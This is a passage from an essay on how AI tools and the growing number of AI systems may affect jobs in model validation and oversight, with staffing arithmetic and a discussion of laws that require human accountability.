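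Whether this is enough to protect jobs depends on how fast the number of AI systems grows and how fast the time needed to check each one falls. The hypothetical bank with 300 important models needed 18 validators when a review took eight weeks. If AI tools cut that to four weeks, nine would be enough. If the bank then doubled its number of models, it would need 18 again. A company whose AI systems increase by 50% a year has to cut the checking time per system by a third each year to keep its team the same size.

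Nobody seems to have published figures on how much time AI tools save in model validation or audit, so it's unclear which rate is higher. Companies may also respond by checking each system less. A retailer with 500 agents might test only the 50 that can spend money and monitor the rest automatically. In that case, the number of systems could grow tenfold without much new hiring.

The law often requires a person to be accountable, which limits how far a company can automate. British banks must name a senior manager for model risk, and the AI Act requires human overseers for high-risk systems. The SAFE AI Act would let the US government require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" in their research. Rules that require people to review individual decisions can protect many jobs, because the work grows with the number of decisions. But a requirement to name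 one senior manager protects only that manager's job, because the manager can sign off work done by ten analysts or by two analysts and several AI agents.
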